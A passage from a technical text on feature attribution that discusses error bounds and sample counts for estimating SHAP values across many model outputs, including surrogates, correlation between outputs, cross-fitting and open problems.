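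The proofs use only the triangle inequality, so they also hold for Euclidean length. If the error in each list v(S) has length at most ε, the error in each feature's list of attributions has length at most 2ε. This bound applies to reduced-order methods, which compress the outputs. If 1,000 outputs always lie within ε of a 20-dimensional space, the attributions for 20 combinations of outputs are enough to reconstruct those for all 1,000, with an error of at most 2ε per feature. A sample of coalitions can suggest such a space, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs for every other coalition lie within ε of it.

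Tree surrogates need little adaptation for several outputs, because a leaf can hold a list of values instead of one number. Each feature gets the same fraction of every value in the list. One tree can serve all outputs, though it must use the same splits for all of them. Correction by sampling, as in Witter and colleagues' method, is unbiased for each output, and its total variance is the sum of the per-output variances.

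The error bound for sums of product games can be computed in advance. A kernel model with several outputs often multiplies the same products by different coefficients for each output, so QuadraSHAP can integrate each product game once for all outputs. If its error for every product is at most e, the error for an output is at most e times the sum of the absolute values of that output's coefficients. Mohammadi and colleagues show that their certificate improves steadily with the number of evaluation points, so a program can find the smallest sufficient number by binary search. If the largest of these sums across the outputs is 50 and the user wants an error of at most 10^-6, the program needs a bound of 2 × 10^-8 per product.

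### Bounds that are still missing

The extensions above have the same weaknesses as the one-output bounds. For regression, the error depends on the gaps from the closest additive game, summed over the outputs, and nobody can compute these for a large model. The heuristic check by Chen and colleagues, which compares a small sample's estimate with a large one's, works equally well for several outputs but does not prove a bound. The empirical inequality for sampled orderings avoids the problem, but its estimator is often less accurate than regression. A computable, valid bound for regression would be more useful than any further extension to more outputs.

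The bounds also make little use of correlation between outputs, which Biccari and colleagues list as another open problem. If all 50,000 outputs were copies of each other, the 1,659 orderings needed for one output would be enough for all of them, but the formula would still give 3,823. A perfect treatment of correlation could therefore reduce the number of orderings by at most a factor of 2.3 here.

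The number of orderings can be reduced further if some output's exact SHAP values are already known. The program can then subtract a multiple of that output from the others and estimate SHAP values only for the remainder. For example, suppose output A has known values 7, 5 and 0, and a third output is 4x1 + 2x2 + 7x1x2. Feature 1 contributes 4 or 11 to this output, depending on the ordering, with a standard deviation of 3.5. After subtracting A, only x1x2 remains and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same accuracy takes 49 times fewer orderings. But the outputs of one large network are usually equally hard to explain, so the known values would have to come from a simpler model of the same task.

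Adaptive choices cause a different problem, which is bias. If a program tries several surrogates for each of 1,000 outputs and keeps whichever gives the most plausible attributions after correction, the correction is biased because the choice of surrogate depends on the coalitions used to correct it. Cross-fitting prevents this when the program fits and selects each surrogate on parts of the sample not used to correct it, but not when the program chooses after seeing the corrected results.

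For networks trained to output SHAP values, the link between the loss and the average error holds for each output and therefore for their sum. FastSHAP already averages its training objective over classes. But an average over inputs and classes can hide poor attributions for a rare class, and there is still no guarantee for a single new input. The only general remedy among these methods is to correct the network's output by sampling and compute an error bound from the sampled lists, which loses much of the network's speed advantage.

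It is not known how close these methods are to the best possible. Musco and Witter note that the number of evaluations in their theorem is close to optimal for fitting linear models in general. But the regression for SHAP values always has the same known matrix, so a method that needs fewer evaluations could still exist for it.

When every output must be accurate, some growth with q is unavoidable. Suppose a model's outputs include every possible game with values 0 and 1. For any set of coalitions that a program evaluates, two of these outputs agree on the whole set, but on all other coalitions one is 1 only when feature 1 is present and the other is 1 only when it is absent. The program must therefore give both outputs the same estimate. With many features and comparatively few evaluations, their SHAP values for feature 1 differ by almost 2, so at least one estimate is off by almost 1. Such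 a model would need 2^(2^n) outputs, so the example does not show whether the factor ln(2nq/δ) is necessary for a model with 50,000 outputs.
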